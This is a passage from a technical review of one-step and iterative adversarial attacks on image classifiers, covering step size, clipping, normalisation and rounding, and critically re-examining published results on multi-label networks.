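| Third image | 6 and 9 |

Searching for a separate ε for each image, up to a limit of 9, succeeds on all three images. No single fixed ε succeeds on more than two, and ε = 4 succeeds on only one. Calling both results "the success rate at ε ≤ 9" would hide this difference.

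A white-box attacker can check each image before using it, so searching over ε is a realistic strategy. It is also good practice for a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible. But it is misleading to try many fixed values of ε on the test images and report only the best result as the attack's performance.

Part of that result is luck. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time at each of ten step sizes, and someone tests each step size on a different sample of 100 images. The best of the ten success rates will be about 15% on average. The effect is smaller if all ten tests use the same images, because their results will be more alike. But it recurs whenever the experimenter picks a new ε for another target or dataset, as Song and colleagues did. Comparing two attacks also becomes unfair if only one is tuned this way. Choosing ε on separate images or reporting the results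 for every ε avoids the problem.

### Early measurements of accuracy against ε

Goodfellow and colleagues chose one ε for each dataset. On MNIST they used 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is 64 grey levels and would be obvious in a photograph. They argued that MNIST pixels encode little more than "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate such changes, and people can still read the digits easily. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used 0.1, and a convolutional network misclassified 87.15%. They applied this step to preprocessed photographs with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it was about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

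In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues varied ε from 2 to 128 levels for the untargeted step on ImageNet. The accuracy of Inception v3 dropped at ε = 2, stayed roughly the same up to ε = 32, then slowly fell to almost zero at 128. They attribute the second fall to the loss of the image content, which even people can no longer recognise at that point. For their other experiments they kept ε at 16 or below, since people see such changes as slight noise if they notice them at all.

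For the targeted step towards the least likely class, the curve in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* turns back up:

| ε (0 to 255 scale) | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| unperturbed | 78.4% |
| 2 | 30.8% |
| 4 | 27.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% |
| 16 | 29.5% |

A deeper network showed the same pattern, with 30.0% at ε = 4 and 8 and 31.6% at ε = 16. Increasing the step from 4 to 16 therefore did not strengthen the attack, and a tester who used only ε = 16 would have slightly overestimated the robustness of both networks.

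In these figures, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted only the target class. They tried to find a suitable ε for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, but targeted FGS made Inception v3 output a random target on 2% of them and the least likely class on none. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it succeeded for 51% of random targets but 1% of the hardest ones. No choice of ε can help when the gradient points in a direction that never leads to the target.

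### What clipping does

A step can push a pixel beyond the range that an image can store. For example, if a value is 252 and FGS adds 8, clipping reduces the result from 260 to 255, so the actual change is 3. Since the original value lies within the range, clipping moves the new value back towards it and never past it. Clipping therefore can't increase the change to any value, or the L∞ norm, L2 norm or RMSD. This makes ε only an upper limit on the distortion, so a report should give the size measured after clipping.

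Clipping barely changes the perturbation of a photograph made up of mid-tones. It can remove much more from an MNIST digit, where nearly every pixel is black or white and can move in only one direction. If half the steps point out of the valid range, half the pixels don't change, and the RMSD of an FGS perturbation falls from ε to about 0.71ε.

Clipping also alters the balance between labels. In the three-label example, the FGS direction is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Suppose that pixel 2 is already at 0 and can't go down. The logits then change as follows:

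| | Change without clipping | Change with pixel 2 stuck |
|---|---|---|
| person | −0.9ε | −0.6ε |
| sheep | +0.6ε | +0.2ε |
| car | −0.4ε | −0.2ε |

"Sheep" loses the most, because pixel 2 contributed most of its increase. This one stuck pixel raises the smallest step that produces "sheep" from ε = 2.2 to ε = 5. "Car" now remains predicted up to ε = 15 instead of 7.5, as long as the other pixels can still change.

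*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) observes that restricting pixels to their valid range tends to increase the smallest perturbation an attack needs. The paper computes guaranteed lower bounds on the size of that perturbation, and accounting for the pixel range raised these bounds by 20% on average.

### Clipped FGS is optimal for a linear loss, but clipped FG is not

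Computing a step first and clipping it afterwards looks like a crude repair. For FGS it is exactly right, provided that the loss is linear. The attacker has to make g·r as negative as possible while changing no value by more than ε and keeping every value between 0 and 255. Together, these limits mean that the change to value i must lie between

max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 255 − xᵢ)

Each value can move within its own interval, regardless of how the others move. The best choice is to move each value to the end of its interval that lowers the loss, as FGS followed by clipping does.

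FG is different because a single L2 limit applies to the changes in all the values together. If clipping reduces one change, the attacker could make the others larger and stay within the limit, but clipped FG doesn't adjust them.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, solve a closely related problem. They look for the smallest perturbation that makes a linear classifier switch from one class to another while every pixel stays in range. Under the L∞ norm, the solution is a clipped sign step. Under the L2 norm, it is a clipped multiple of the gradient, with the multiplier as an unknown. The same reasoning applies when the attacker fixes the norm and minimises the loss. The best perturbation has the form

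r = clip(x − λg) − x

The attacker raises λ until the L2 norm of r, measured after clipping, reaches ε. If every value with a non-zero slope reaches its limit first, the norm cannot reach ε.

In an optimal perturbation, all the unclipped values share the same λ. If one of them had moved less than the others relative to its slope, moving it slightly further and the others slightly less would lower the loss without using more of the L2 budget.

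For the earlier four-value gradient, (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1), FG with ε = 4 changes the image's values by (−3.2, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8). Suppose the first value is 1, so it can fall by only 1, and the others can change by the full amount without leaving the valid range.

| | Perturbation | L2 norm | Predicted reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG before clipping | (−3.2, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8) | 4 | 2.00 |
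| FG after clipping | (−1, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8) | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| Best valid step | (−1, 2.58, −2.58, −1.29) | 4 | 1.56 |

Clipping shortens the step by more than a third. The best valid step keeps the same first change but enlarges the other three until the length is 4 again, as λ rises from 8 to 12.9.

Finding λ doesn't require running the network again. The norm of the clipped perturbation never falls as λ rises, so bisection works. Hein and Andriushchenko give an exact method that sorts the n pixel values by the λ at which each reaches its limit. This takes time proportional to n log n, which is fast even for a large photograph.

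The correction makes the most difference to images with many black and white pixels. If half of an FG step's squared length points out of the valid range, clipping halves the predicted reduction in the loss. Scaling up the remaining changes to restore the step's original L2 length brings the reduction back to 71% of its unclipped value, provided those pixels stay within range. The gain is negligible on a mid-tone photograph. Even without the correction, searching over ε partly makes up for clipping, because a larger ε also lengthens the unclipped changes. The correction matters more when comparing FG with another attack at a fixed L2 limit, because clipping leaves the FG step shorter than the limit allows.

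These optimality results apply to the linear approximation. Hein and Andriushchenko warn that their solution may not change the decision of a nonlinear classifier. They therefore search over the size of the gap that the linear solution has to close and test the classifier on the results.

### Clipping is not the same as projecting onto the ε-ball

Programmers often use "clip" both for keeping pixel values within the valid range and for keeping the perturbed image within the attacker's budget, a distance of at most ε from the original. Researchers call the set of images within this distance the ε-ball. Projection moves an image outside the ball to the nearest point in it.

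In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues combine both in one formula:

min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

Suppose the original value x is 252, ε is 8, and an iterative attack has produced 265. The budget caps the result at 260 and the pixel range caps it at 255, so the formula returns 255. If x were 200, the formula would return 208 for the same attack value.

An iterative attack needs projection because its small steps can add up to more than ε. FGS and FG take a single step that already has the right length, so projection leaves it unchanged. They only need the result clipped to the valid pixel range. A function that projects but doesn't clip to this range does nothing useful for them.

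With the L2 norm, projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε without changing its direction. An attacker can project before or after clipping, and either order gives a valid image within the budget. Neither order finds the best valid step, because neither increases the changes to pixels that could still move further within the valid range.

Carlini and Wagner describe another problem with clipping in iterative attacks. If an optimiser keeps a running record of earlier steps, clipping changes the image without updating that record. FGS and FG take only one step, so they can clip at the end without this problem.

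### Networks that normalise their inputs

Many image classifiers preprocess their input by subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. If the attacker computes the step after this preprocessing, ε is measured in standard deviations of each channel rather than in pixel values.

Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. The attacker wants a change of 8 levels, or 0.031, and adds that amount to the normalised values. Converting back to pixel values multiplies the change by 0.25, so the pixels move by only 2 levels. The network then looks more robust than it is, because the change was a quarter of the reported size.

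Clipping to the wrong range causes a more obvious error. After normalisation, the valid range for this channel is −2 to 2. If a program clips to 0 and 1 instead, then on the original 0-to-1 scale every pixel darker than 0.5 becomes 0.5 and every pixel brighter than 0.75 becomes 0.75. This clipping enlarges the changes, because many original values lie outside the range. The network may well give wrong answers for these images, but mainly because the program has removed most of their contrast.

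The simplest solution is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the network. The attacker then supplies unnormalised pixels, and backpropagation returns the gradient with respect to them, so the step size and the valid range stay in pixel units.

For FGS, an attacker working with normalised values can divide ε by each channel's standard deviation. This gives the same step as working in pixel units, because normalisation doesn't change the sign of any slope. FG is harder to correct because normalisation can change the direction of its step. Suppose that two channels have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, and that a pixel has the same slope in both after normalisation. In pixel units the slope is 1.5 times as steep in the first channel, so FG should change that channel 1.5 times as much as the second. An FG step in normalised space instead changes the second channel 1.5 times as much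 as the first.

### Saving the image in 8 bits

Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, although a network can process fractions of one. Rounding to the nearest level when saving an image erases every change smaller than half a level. On the 0 to 255 scale, an FGS perturbation with ε = 0.4 disappears, while one with ε = 0.6 becomes a change of one full level everywhere.

Rounding to whole pixel levels erases any FG change smaller than half a level. With ε = 8 on a 299 by 299 colour image, at most 256 of the 268,203 values can change by half a level or more, since 256 changes of 0.5 already have an L2 norm of 8. If the gradient is spread fairly evenly, rounding erases the entire perturbation. An attack that succeeds in memory may therefore fail after someone saves and reloads the image.

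Rounding can also make a perturbation larger. The FG step (−3.2, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8) rounds to (−3, 2, −2, −1), whose L2 norm is 4.24 rather than 4. An attacker with a strict limit has to measure the perturbation after rounding and, if necessary, choose a slightly smaller ε. FGS avoids this if ε is a whole number of pixel levels.

Carlini and Wagner note that most earlier work ignored the rounding of pixel values to whole levels. This seldom mattered, because an FGS step of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale is about 25 levels, and rounding rarely affects the success rate of a change that large. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, so they always round before counting a success. When rounding makes an attack fail, they repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

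Two programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. The first is converting to whole numbers by cutting off the fraction instead of rounding. A pixel of 100 that should rise by 0.8 then stays at 100, while one that should fall by 0.2 drops to 99. The second is failing to clip. An 8-bit number can't hold 260, and some programs wrap it around to 4, which turns a nearly white pixel almost black. The correct order is to clip, round, convert to 8 bits, and only then test the network.

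The file format also matters because a lossless format such as PNG preserves the rounded values, while JPEG compression alters them. Kurakin and colleagues found that classifiers returned to their original answer far more often after JPEG encoding, blur or added noise than after changes to brightness or contrast. For images from iterative attacks, this happened 80% to 90% of the time in some cases. Images from one-step attacks were the most resistant to these transformations.

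### Checking a toolkit's conventions

Most people run these attacks with a ready-made toolkit, so the meaning of ε depends on the toolkit's code. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, for example, describes ε only as a parameter that controls the size of the perturbation. Clipping to the valid range is optional in that version, so a user who doesn't turn it on can get pixel values outside the range an image file can store.

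The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and torchattacks are other common choices. Names and default settings can change from one version to the next, so it is worth running a few tests on the installed version before trusting its results. They need only a handful of images:

| What to find out | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and unit of ε | Attack an image with no values near the limits and subtract the original | FGS: every non-zero change has size ε. FG: the L2 norm is ε |
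| Whether the attack is targeted | Take a very small step and recompute the loss for the target | The loss falls |
| Clip range | Attack an image containing black and white pixels with a large ε | The lowest and highest values match the limits of the pixel range |
| Effect of normalisation | Convert the output back to pixels and measure the change again | The size still matches ε |
| Treatment of batches | Attack an image alone, then together with others | The perturbation is the same |

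When running a targeted attack, a program may treat the label it receives as the correct class unless the user sets a separate option. Without that option, the attack steps away from the intended target, and the low success rate is easy to mistake for robustness.

A toolkit designed for multi-class networks may take a single class number as the target and apply a softmax loss to the logits. To use it on a multi-label network, the user then has to supply the sigmoid loss, the 0 or 1 target for each label and the mask for set C. Printing the weights σ(z) − t for one image and comparing them with a hand calculation will show whether the program is using the right loss.

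## Judging the result: measured performance on multi-label networks

After clipping and rounding the perturbed image, the tester runs the network on it and compares the decisions with the target. For a multi-class network, the tester has only one decision to check. A multi-label attack with two target labels can flip one, miss the other and accidentally change a third, so the tester needs several measures to distinguish these outcomes.

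### Measures of success

Suppose a photograph shows a person and a car, and the network has 20 labels. The attacker wants to replace "person" with "sheep" and leave everything else alone. Set A contains "person" and "sheep", set B contains the other 18 labels, and the desired answer is "sheep, car". Four measures are useful:

- The Hamming loss on A is the share of labels in A that failed to change. The attacker wants it to be 0.
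- The Hamming loss on B is the share of labels in B that changed. The attacker wants this to be 0 too.
- F1 compares the labels the network reports with the ones the attacker wants it to report. It is twice the number of labels on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. A perfect attack scores 1.
- All-or-nothing success counts an attack only if every label in A and B has its desired value.

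| Network's answer after the attack | Hamming loss on A | Hamming loss on B | F1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person, car (no effect) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | failure |
| car, dog | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 | failure |
| person, sheep, car | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | failure |
| sheep, car | 0 | 0 | 1 | success |

F1 is the same for an attack that does nothing and one that removes "person" but adds "dog". A single Hamming loss over all 20 labels would be even more misleading. The unaltered photograph already matches the desired answer on 18 of them, so an attack with no effect would have a loss of only 0.1.

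Counting an attack as successful only when every label matches its target fits the definition of a targeted multi-label adversarial example, but an attack that misses one label then counts the same as one that misses them all. If each of 20 labels independently had a 99% chance of matching its target, the attack would succeed only about 82% of the time.

Another kind of measure depends on the order of the scores instead of a threshold. For one image, the area under the curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs of one label that should be present and one that should be absent in which the network scores the first label higher. AUC can show that an attack moved the scores in the right direction even if no decision changed.

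### Changing two labels and holding eighteen

Song and colleagues tested six attacks on their version of Inception v3. The network averages about one wrong label per image, so using only images it labels entirely correctly excludes many of the harder photographs.

The "random case" used 1,000 images from each dataset. For each image, one present and one absent label were picked at random as set A, and the other 18 were held fixed. ε was tuned between 0 and 10 for FGS and FG.

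The other four attacks are iterative. ML-CW penalises each label that is on the wrong side of its threshold. ML-DP treats the network as linear, solves for all the labels together and repeats this up to 20 times. Rank I and Rank II push the scores toward the desired order without using the threshold. The table leaves out Rank I, which did worse than Rank II here.

| Dataset | Attack | RMSD (levels) | A labels unchanged | B labels changed | F1 |
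|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | FGS | 5.93 | 90.5% | 0.6% | 0.14 |
| | FG | 5.87 | 91.0% | 1.8% | 0.16 |
| | ML-DP | 11.07 | 71.5% | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| | ML-CW | 2.45 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.93 |
| | Rank II | 5.22 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| VOC 2012 | FGS | 5.94 | 94.0% | 1.2% | 0.17 |
| | FG | 5.89 | 89.0% | 0.8% | 0.14 |
| | ML-DP | 10.22 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 0.14 |
| | ML-CW | 2.39 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
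| | Rank II | 5.39 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.97 |

FGS and FG changed few labels overall, so their low figures for set B don't show that they protected the held labels well. An attack that returned the original image would score 0% on set B.

Their F1 scores are also about what unaltered images would get. If the network's predicted labels don't change, F1 is 0 for an image with one label and 0.5 for an image with two. An attack with no effect would therefore average 0.15 if three in ten images had two labels and the rest had one.

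Song and colleagues don't report how often an attack met every target, but their Hamming losses imply limits. On VOC 2007, FGS flipped 9.5% of the A labels. An attack succeeds only if both of the image's A labels flip and its B labels stay the same, so FGS succeeded on at most 9.5% of the images. By the same reasoning, FG succeeded on at most 9%. For ML-CW, the average image had 0.10 wrong labels in A and 0.07 in B, so at least 83% of its attacks met every target.

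ML-CW achieved this with less than half the distortion, but it could take 10,000 gradient computations (ten searches of 1,000 steps each), where FGS needs one. Repeating an attack isn't enough by itself, since ML-DP is also iterative but used almost twice the distortion of FGS and still left most A labels unchanged.

FGS and FG performed badly even though Song and colleagues chose the best ε for each case.

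### Reversing every label

In the extreme case, the attack has to reverse all 20 labels, and there are no held labels to get in the way.

| Attack | RMSD, VOC 2007 | Labels unchanged, VOC 2007 | AUC, VOC 2007 | Labels unchanged, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 9.84 | 94.3% | 0.04 | 94.2% |
| FG | 8.19 | 94.4% | 0.05 | 94.6% |
| ML-DP | 19.23 | 91.6% | 0.11 | 91.2% |
| ML-CW | 9.19 | 55.1% | 0.86 | 5.2% |
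| Rank I | 3.91 | 84.5% | 0.93 | 89.7% |
| Rank II | 6.29 | 87.6% | 0.93 | 90.3% |

On VOC 2007, FGS flipped an average of 1.15 of the 20 labels. The other labels were far from flipping, judging by the AUC, which measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order the attacker wants. Before the attack, every present label scored above every absent one, the reverse of the attacker's goal, so the AUC started at 0. FGS raised it only to 0.04. Rank I and Rank II raised it to 0.93, almost reversing the order of the scores, although most labels stayed on the same side of the threshold.

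Song and colleagues also report mean average precision, another ranking measure, on which FGS scores 0.78. This score mainly reflects how many labels the attacker wants to be present, rather than how well the attack works. When 19 of 20 labels should be present, the original order already scores 0.86.

The RMSD of 9.84 suggests that the best ε for FGS was 10, the largest value allowed, and that clipping slightly reduced the step. A larger ε might have flipped more labels, but it would have made the changes more visible. In the random case, the RMSD of 5.93 suggests an ε of about 6, well below the limit, so the limit doesn't explain why the attack failed.

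ML-CW left 55% of the labels unchanged on VOC 2007 but only 5% on VOC 2012, even though the network was about equally accurate on both datasets. The paper doesn't explain this gap.

The extreme-case results probably come from 100 images per dataset, not the stated 1,000. With 1,000 images and 20 labels, each mismatched label adds 0.00005 to the Hamming loss, so the fourth decimal could be any digit. All twelve printed losses end in 0 or 5, as they would with 100 images. Several rows of the random case show the same pattern, including both one-step rows for VOC 2012. This is only an inference from the rounding. A sample of 100 would barely affect the contrast with ML-CW, but with two A labels per image the standard error would be about two percentage points, so the small differences between FGS and FG are weak evidence that the two methods differ.

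### The FG distortion doesn't fit the printed formula

The RMSD values reported for FG are impossible under the formula that Song and colleagues give. On a 299 by 299 colour image, a step with an L2 norm of at most 10 has an RMSD of at most 0.019 levels. An RMSD of 5.87 requires an L2 norm of about 3,040.

A different pixel scale doesn't explain the gap, because the RMSD could reach only 4.9 levels even if ε = 10 referred to pixels between 0 and 1.

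The simplest explanation is that the code divided the gradient by its root mean square instead of its L2 norm. ε would then be the RMSD before clipping, and all four reported FG values would fit between 0 and 10. If this guess from the numbers is right, the results are still valid for a step along the gradient, and only the meaning of ε changes. Following the printed formula with ε up to 10 will leave the images practically unaltered and probably won't reproduce even the reported success.

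If this explanation is right, the FGS and FG perturbations have almost equal L2 length in the random case. Comparing them at equal length favours FG, but FG did slightly worse than FGS on VOC 2007 and slightly better on VOC 2012.

### Showing as many labels as possible

Liu and colleagues tested nine attacks, including FGS and FG, which they call FGSM and FGM. They attacked ML-GCN and their own rebuild of Song and colleagues' network design, which they call ML-LIW. They trained each network on VOC 2007, VOC 2012, NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO.

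Most attacks used up to 1,000 images per dataset that the network had classified correctly. Every attack tried to switch on all labels. Success required 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 or all 20 labels on the VOC datasets, with further goals of 33 and 65 on the two larger datasets, which have about 80 labels.

The table gives the success rates for the easiest goal, two labels. It also includes PGD, an iterative attack that takes small FGS steps from a random starting point near the image.

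| Network | Dataset | FGS | FG | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN | VOC 2007 | 0.9% | 48.1% | 100% |
| | VOC 2012 | 28.5% | 41.5% | 100% |
| | NUS-WIDE | 0.3% | 26.7% | 100% |
| | MS-COCO | 4.4% | 53.3% | 100% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2007 | 29.3% | 41.4% | 98.0% |
| | VOC 2012 | 41.7% | 38.8% | 100% |
| | NUS-WIDE | 81.0% | 78.1% | 100% |
| | MS-COCO | 99.3% | 74.2% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues say that FG is more stable because L2 normalisation preserves the direction of the gradient, but their step sizes differ too much to tell whether this is the reason. They used ε = 0.3 for FGS and ε = 1.0 for FG, on images of 448 by 448 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The FGS step changes each of the 602,112 values by about 76 levels on a 0 to 255 scale and has an L2 norm of about 233 before clipping. The FG step has an L2 norm of 1, so the FGS step is more than 200 times as long.

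Both settings are extreme. The FGS step is larger than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on black-and-white digits, and it badly damages a photograph. The FG step has an RMSD of a third of a level, so saving the image would round much of it away. FGS still did better than FG on ML-LIW for three of the four datasets, which also counts against a general advantage for L2 normalisation.

The paper's text disagrees with its tables in two places. It attributes FGS's 99.3% success rate to ML-LIW trained on NUS-WIDE, but the table lists that rate under MS-COCO and gives 81.0% for NUS-WIDE. The text also claims that neither one-step attack works when the goal is five or more labels. But in the table, FGS reached five labels on 83.2% of the MS-COCO images and nine labels on 47.4%, again with ML-LIW. The claim holds or nearly holds for ML-GCN, where neither attack reached five labels on more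 than 0.8% of any dataset's images.

### Some images meet the goal before the attack

Success depends only on how many labels the network outputs, so an image that already has two labels meets the easiest goal without any perturbation. The VOC 2007 images in the experiment had 1.293 labels on average. If each had at least one, up to 29.3% had two or more. FGS succeeded on exactly 29.3% of the images with ML-LIW, so it may have added almost no labels. FG reached 41.4% on the same network, so it must have added labels to some images.

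The 0.9% that FGS achieved on ML-GCN is stranger, because about 5.9% of the images would meet the goal without any attack, even if the extra labels all belonged to images with six labels each. FGS therefore probably made the network report fewer labels on many images, although its gradient was meant to add them. The step was likely too large, since a change of 76 levels can wipe out the features the network needs to detect any label.

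The opposite may have happened with ML-LIW on MS-COCO. That network was inaccurate even before the attack, with a Hamming loss of 0.086, or about seven wrong labels per image. MS-COCO photographs seldom show that many kinds of object, so most of the errors must be labels assigned to objects that were absent. Such a network might assign many labels to any badly disturbed image, whatever the direction of the disturbance.

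A random control would settle both questions. The tester could change each pixel by 0.3, choosing the sign at random, and count the labels again. If the gradient matters, FGS should clearly beat this control. The published results include no such test, so the 99.3% is weak evidence that the targeted gradient worked.

### The single step can rank networks wrongly

ML-GCN appears more robust than ML-LIW when tested with FGS. The attack made ML-GCN output two labels on 4.4% of the MS-COCO images, compared with 99.3% for ML-LIW.

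PGD suggests the opposite at the harder goals:

| Dataset and goal | PGD on ML-GCN | PGD on ML-LIW |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, 9 labels | 100% | 29.9% |
| VOC 2007, all 20 labels | 100% | 0% |
| MS-COCO, all 80 labels | 68.3% | 0% |

Results from a different group of attacks support the second ranking. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models*, adapted eight attacks that query a network without using its gradient. Three use the network's scores and five use only its decisions. When the goal was to hide all the labels in an image, most of these attacks had success rates above 60% on ML-GCN and above 30% on ML-LIW.

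These comparisons show that a low success rate for FGS is weak evidence of how well a network will resist a stronger attack. They don't prove that ML-LIW is safer, because it was less accurate and a network can resist attacks with one goal but not another.

### Is the number of steps to blame?

We can't settle this from Song and colleagues' experiments alone, because ML-CW differs from FGS in more than the number of steps. Part of its advantage could come from its hinge loss.

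Liu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in this respect. They also ran BIM with the same target. BIM repeats the FGS step, recomputing the gradient each time. It took up to 40 steps of 0.002, so it could change a value by at most 0.08, about a quarter of the FGS step. It still reached two labels on at least 96.7% of the images for every network and dataset. On ML-GCN trained on VOC 2007, it switched on all 20 labels for 98.9% of the images, while FGS never reached five.

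However, Liu and colleagues used a fixed ε for FGS, and a smaller one might well have worked better on ML-GCN. Song and colleagues did tune ε. Each study covers a weakness of the other, and in both, the one-step attacks did much worse than the best iterative ones. This is fairly strong evidence that recomputing the gradient helps on multi-label networks, although neither study compared a tuned FGS with an iterative attack under the same loss and distortion limit.

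The evidence covers only a few kinds of target. Song and colleagues also tried to remove "person" or add "sheep" while keeping the other 19 labels unchanged, but they ran only ML-CW, Rank I and Rank II on these tasks. They therefore report no results for FGS on a single label, where it is most likely to succeed.

### Adding labels is harder than hiding them

*Comprehensive Comparisons of Gradient-Based Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared attacks on six kinds of target and found that adding labels was harder than hiding them. It also found that the perturbed images transferred poorly to other networks.

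The extreme case of Song and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many labels FGS added and removed. On an image with one label, the attacker wants the network to report the other 19, and reporting one of them gives an F1 of about 0.1. FGS averaged an F1 of 0.078 on VOC 2007, which corresponds to about 0.8 added labels per image. It flipped 1.15 labels per image in total, so it must have removed about 0.35. If the images had about 1.3 labels each, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, FGS removed roughly a quarter of the present labels and added about 4% of the absent ones.

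Rank II showed a similar difference when it attacked one label at a time. It removed "person" from all 100 test images but failed to add "sheep" to 15 of them. Song and colleagues point out that every image has many more absent labels than present ones. Rank II could therefore give "sheep" the highest score and still leave it below 0.5.

A success rate for hiding labels therefore shouldn't be taken as the success rate for attacks that also add them. Similarly, the black-box attacks of Chen and colleagues worked for most kinds of target but not for the extreme case, which mostly involves adding labels.

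### Recent studies with a one-step baseline

Few multi-label studies from 2025 and 2026 include a single-step attack. Recent work mostly covers other threats, such as the universal perturbations of Mahmood and Elhamifar or the adversarial patches in *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which change only a small region of an image.

An exception is *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, which includes FGS, PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack as baselines. Its main multi-label experiment tests untargeted attacks on three networks that score 15 diseases. The paper measures the damage by AUROC, the probability that a network scores a radiograph with a disease higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper also reports the structural similarity (SSIM) between the perturbed and original images, which is 1 for identical images, averaged over this experiment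 and a single-disease one.

| Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 | 1 |
| FGS | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0.81 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.508 | 0.85 |

FGS reduced the AUROC almost to chance, and the average AUROC over the three networks was the same under FGS as under PGD. But FGS added conspicuous noise across the whole radiograph, as the low SSIM shows, so the two attacks did not use the same amount of distortion. FGS also beat PGD in three of the paper's six comparisons, which would be surprising if both had the same distortion limit and PGD had enough steps.

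The results differ from those on everyday photographs partly because an untargeted attack has an easier task. It can lower the AUROC by disturbing the scores in any harmful way, while the attacks of Song and colleagues had to produce one particular answer. A single step may therefore disrupt a multi-label network but control its output poorly.

The X-ray experiments also tested whether JPEG compression undoes the attacks. On EfficientNet, it raised the AUROC under PGD from 0.496 to 0.533, but under FGS only from 0.523 to 0.525. Kurakin and colleagues had likewise found that one-step perturbations survive such processing better than iterative ones. Song and colleagues found that JPEG encoding weakened ML-CW and Rank II but was less reliable against larger perturbations. FGS noise is strong enough for a person to spot easily, and that strength may also make it harder for compression to remove.

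## Finding out why a single step missed its target

FGS and FG missed most of their multi-label targets, but their success rates don't show why. The gradient may change along the step, round to zero, or be misleading because of some part of the network. There may also be no image within the perturbation limit that meets the target.

A cheap way to start is to compute the gradient once, take steps of many lengths along it, and plot the loss and each label's logit against ε:

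- If the loss falls and then rises again, the slopes have probably changed.
- If the loss stays exactly flat, the gradient is zero.
- If the loss rises almost from the start, the step has the wrong sign or the gradient is misleading.
- If the loss falls steadily but some label never crosses its threshold, the limit may be too small, or the labels may be pulling against each other.

### The slopes change along the step

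Suppose an image has two input values, and the attacker wants to switch on a label. The label's logit depends on the changes a and b to the two values:

z = −2 + 0.4a + 0.2b − 0.05b²

At the original image, the logit's slopes are 0.4 and 0.2, so FGS raises both values by ε. If the slopes stayed the same, the logit would reach zero at ε = 3.3. But the slopes change along the step, and the actual logit is −2 + 0.6ε − 0.05ε², which peaks at −0.2, so FGS fails at every ε.

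| ε | Predicted logit | Actual logit | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.13 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 5.2 | −2.0 | 2.13 |

At ε = 4, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 2.11, but it falls by only 1.21. The sigmoid loss flattens as a label approaches its target, so the loss would have fallen by only 1.61 even if the logit had changed exactly as predicted. The network's curvature explains the rest of the difference, which is less than half of the total. Comparing predicted and actual logits therefore tests for curvature more directly than comparing losses.

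For the same reason, an upturn in a softmax loss doesn't prove that the network is curved. Dou and colleagues rule out such an upturn when ε is below a certain bound, which is about 0.17 in the three-input softmax example. The step keeps lowering the loss well beyond that value, so the bound is too low to help with diagnosis.

Curvature remains a problem even with a better balance between the labels. JMA, the attack by Tondi and colleagues, solves the linearised targeted problem optimally, so in theory one step is enough, but in practice it sometimes has to recompute the slopes and step again.

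### Recomputing the gradient with BIM and PGD

BIM handles curvature by taking many small steps. For a target t, it starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t)))

Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every value by α against the sign of its slope.
3. Clip the result so that every value stays within ε of the original and inside the pixel range.

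For a multi-label target, L is the sigmoid loss over the labels in A and B. With α = 1, BIM does this in the two-value example:

| Step | Logit's slopes before the step | Total change after it | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | (1, 1) | −1.45 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.1) | (2, 2) | −1.00 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | (3, 2) | −0.60 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0) | (4, 2) | −0.20 |
| 5 | (0.4, 0) | (5, 2) | +0.20 |

After two steps, raising the second value no longer helps, so BIM stops changing it. BIM switches the label on without changing any value by more than 5. FGS with ε = 5 raises both values by 5 and ends at a logit of −0.25.

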